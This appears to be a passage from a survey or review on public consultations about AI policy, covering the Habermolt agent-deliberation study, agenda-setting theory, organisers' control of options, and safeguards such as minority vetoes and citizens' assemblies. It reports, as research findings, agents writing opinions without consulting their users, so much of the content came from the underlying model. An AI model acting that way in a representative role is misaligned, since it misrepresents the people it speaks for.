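Habermolt is a public website where AI agents interview their users and then take part in discussions for them. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and Schulze's rule picks the winner. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared this method with nine others on ten of the site's discussions. Two language models judged whether each method's statement represented the agents' views better than a baseline statement that one model wrote after reading everyone's opinions. They also rated each statement from 1 to 5 on how practical it was as a basis for policy. The table lists five of the ten methods, with the first judge's verdict before the second's.

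| Who wrote the candidates | How the winner was chosen | Preferred to the baseline | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Schulze's rule on agents' rankings | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Agents | Bradley–Terry scores from the same rankings | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model, 15 candidates | Bradley–Terry scores from agents' rankings | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |
| One model, told to be specific | No vote | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
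| One model (the baseline) | No vote | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |

The results depended heavily on who wrote the candidate statements and little on the counting rule. Low and colleagues had expected a conflict between writing to represent a user and writing to win, but the agents' own candidates came out as the most representative. However, the comparison mixes authorship with time, because the agents had written and ranked their statements over weeks, while the single model produced its candidates in one round. The judges disagreed sharply about the model that was told to be specific. That instruction roughly doubled the practicality score, so the wording of a prompt to the drafting model deserves as much scrutiny as the voting rule.

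When agents write the opinions in a public process, the content does not necessarily come from their users. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase, which suggests that much of the content came from the underlying model. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a related process in which agents represented 746 people. The agents moved policies towards the preferences of those they represented, but had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. Participants who are better at instructing an agent may therefore have more influence. Participants considered the agents useful and fair, though most would rather have taken part themselves.

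### Are the organisers agenda setters?

McKelvey's theorem requires a sequence of majority votes, each between the current policy and a new proposal. Most of these consultations instead collect votes, ratings or rankings and calculate a result from them, so an organiser cannot steer participants through a series of votes. Organisers also seldom know people's preferences in advance, but models that predict rankings could remove that obstacle. The Habermas Machine uses such predictions to find statements that the group will like, but an organiser who wanted a particular result could use them to simulate the vote on many lists of options and show people only a list that produced that result.

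The results of public processes on AI behaviour also depend on which options are offered, because this dependence does not require a sequence of votes. The effect varies with what people are asked to do. In Anthropic's process, people judged each statement separately, so a new statement would not change anyone's view of the others, but it could push one of them below the cut-off. In the wiki-style survey of 2023, a new statement could change the scores of all the others. When people rank four answers to a prompt, the most popular answer cannot win if it is not among the four. In all three cases, the organisers' wording of the options adds a framing effect.

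Unlike ordinary agenda setters, developers can also keep their existing rule if they dislike the result of a consultation. The school superintendent who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer still needed the voters' approval. A developer therefore has less reason to manipulate the options to get the policy it wants, but a convenient list could still give it the appearance of public support. A rule that the company changed against its own inclination would therefore be better evidence of public influence than a high rate of agreement with rules it had already written.

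### Safeguards

Open submission worked well in the 2023 survey because other people voted on the new statements. It works less well if additions stay private, as in OpenAI's study of criteria, or arrive too late to collect many votes. A second round of voting after submissions close would give late statements a fairer chance. Neither public voting on additions nor a second round helps a statement that the moderators reject.

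Publishing the filters lets outsiders check them. Huang and colleagues set their moderation criteria in advance and released the anonymised data and code, and the lists in their appendix show what became of each seed. The criteria still involved judgement. A model connected to email could report illegal activity, so a reason for calling the statement about such reporting irrelevant can stop applying. Descriptions of the options can also differ. OpenAI wrote that one of the four answers to each prompt came from GPT-4o, but Hitzig and colleagues describe all four as randomly selected from answers a model had written from different viewpoints.

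Repeated runs would give the most direct evidence of whether the seeds mattered. Organisers could divide participants at random into groups, start each group from different seeds or answers, and compare the results. Principles that emerged from every group would owe little to the starting list, while those from only one would deserve less confidence. The drawback is that each group would have fewer people. Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI reports such a test.

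A minority veto protects people whom a scoring rule can miss. If Anthropic's two opinion groups were equal in size and everyone except a tenth of one group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.9 and pass easily. Under the proportional veto core, those dissenters, 5% of all participants, could block the statement if they preferred more than 95% of the alternatives to it. The veto protects even small groups from the statements they consider worst, but it cannot add a statement that nobody drafted.

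Another approach is to take these choices away from the developer. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, note that a few people usually make the main design decisions in AI development. They argue that questions such as how much weight to give each group's preferences should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would remove the developer's stake in the result, but somebody would still have to write the assembly's agenda. Riker's objection also applies, since people may disagree about procedures as they do about policies.

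A simpler addition would be a final vote between the existing rule and the proposed one, as in legislatures that vote on the status quo last. In OpenAI's case, such a vote would also have tested whether the researchers had understood the participants' comments. The company could still decide which of several popular proposals to put to the vote, so participants would need a way to force a vote on one it left out.
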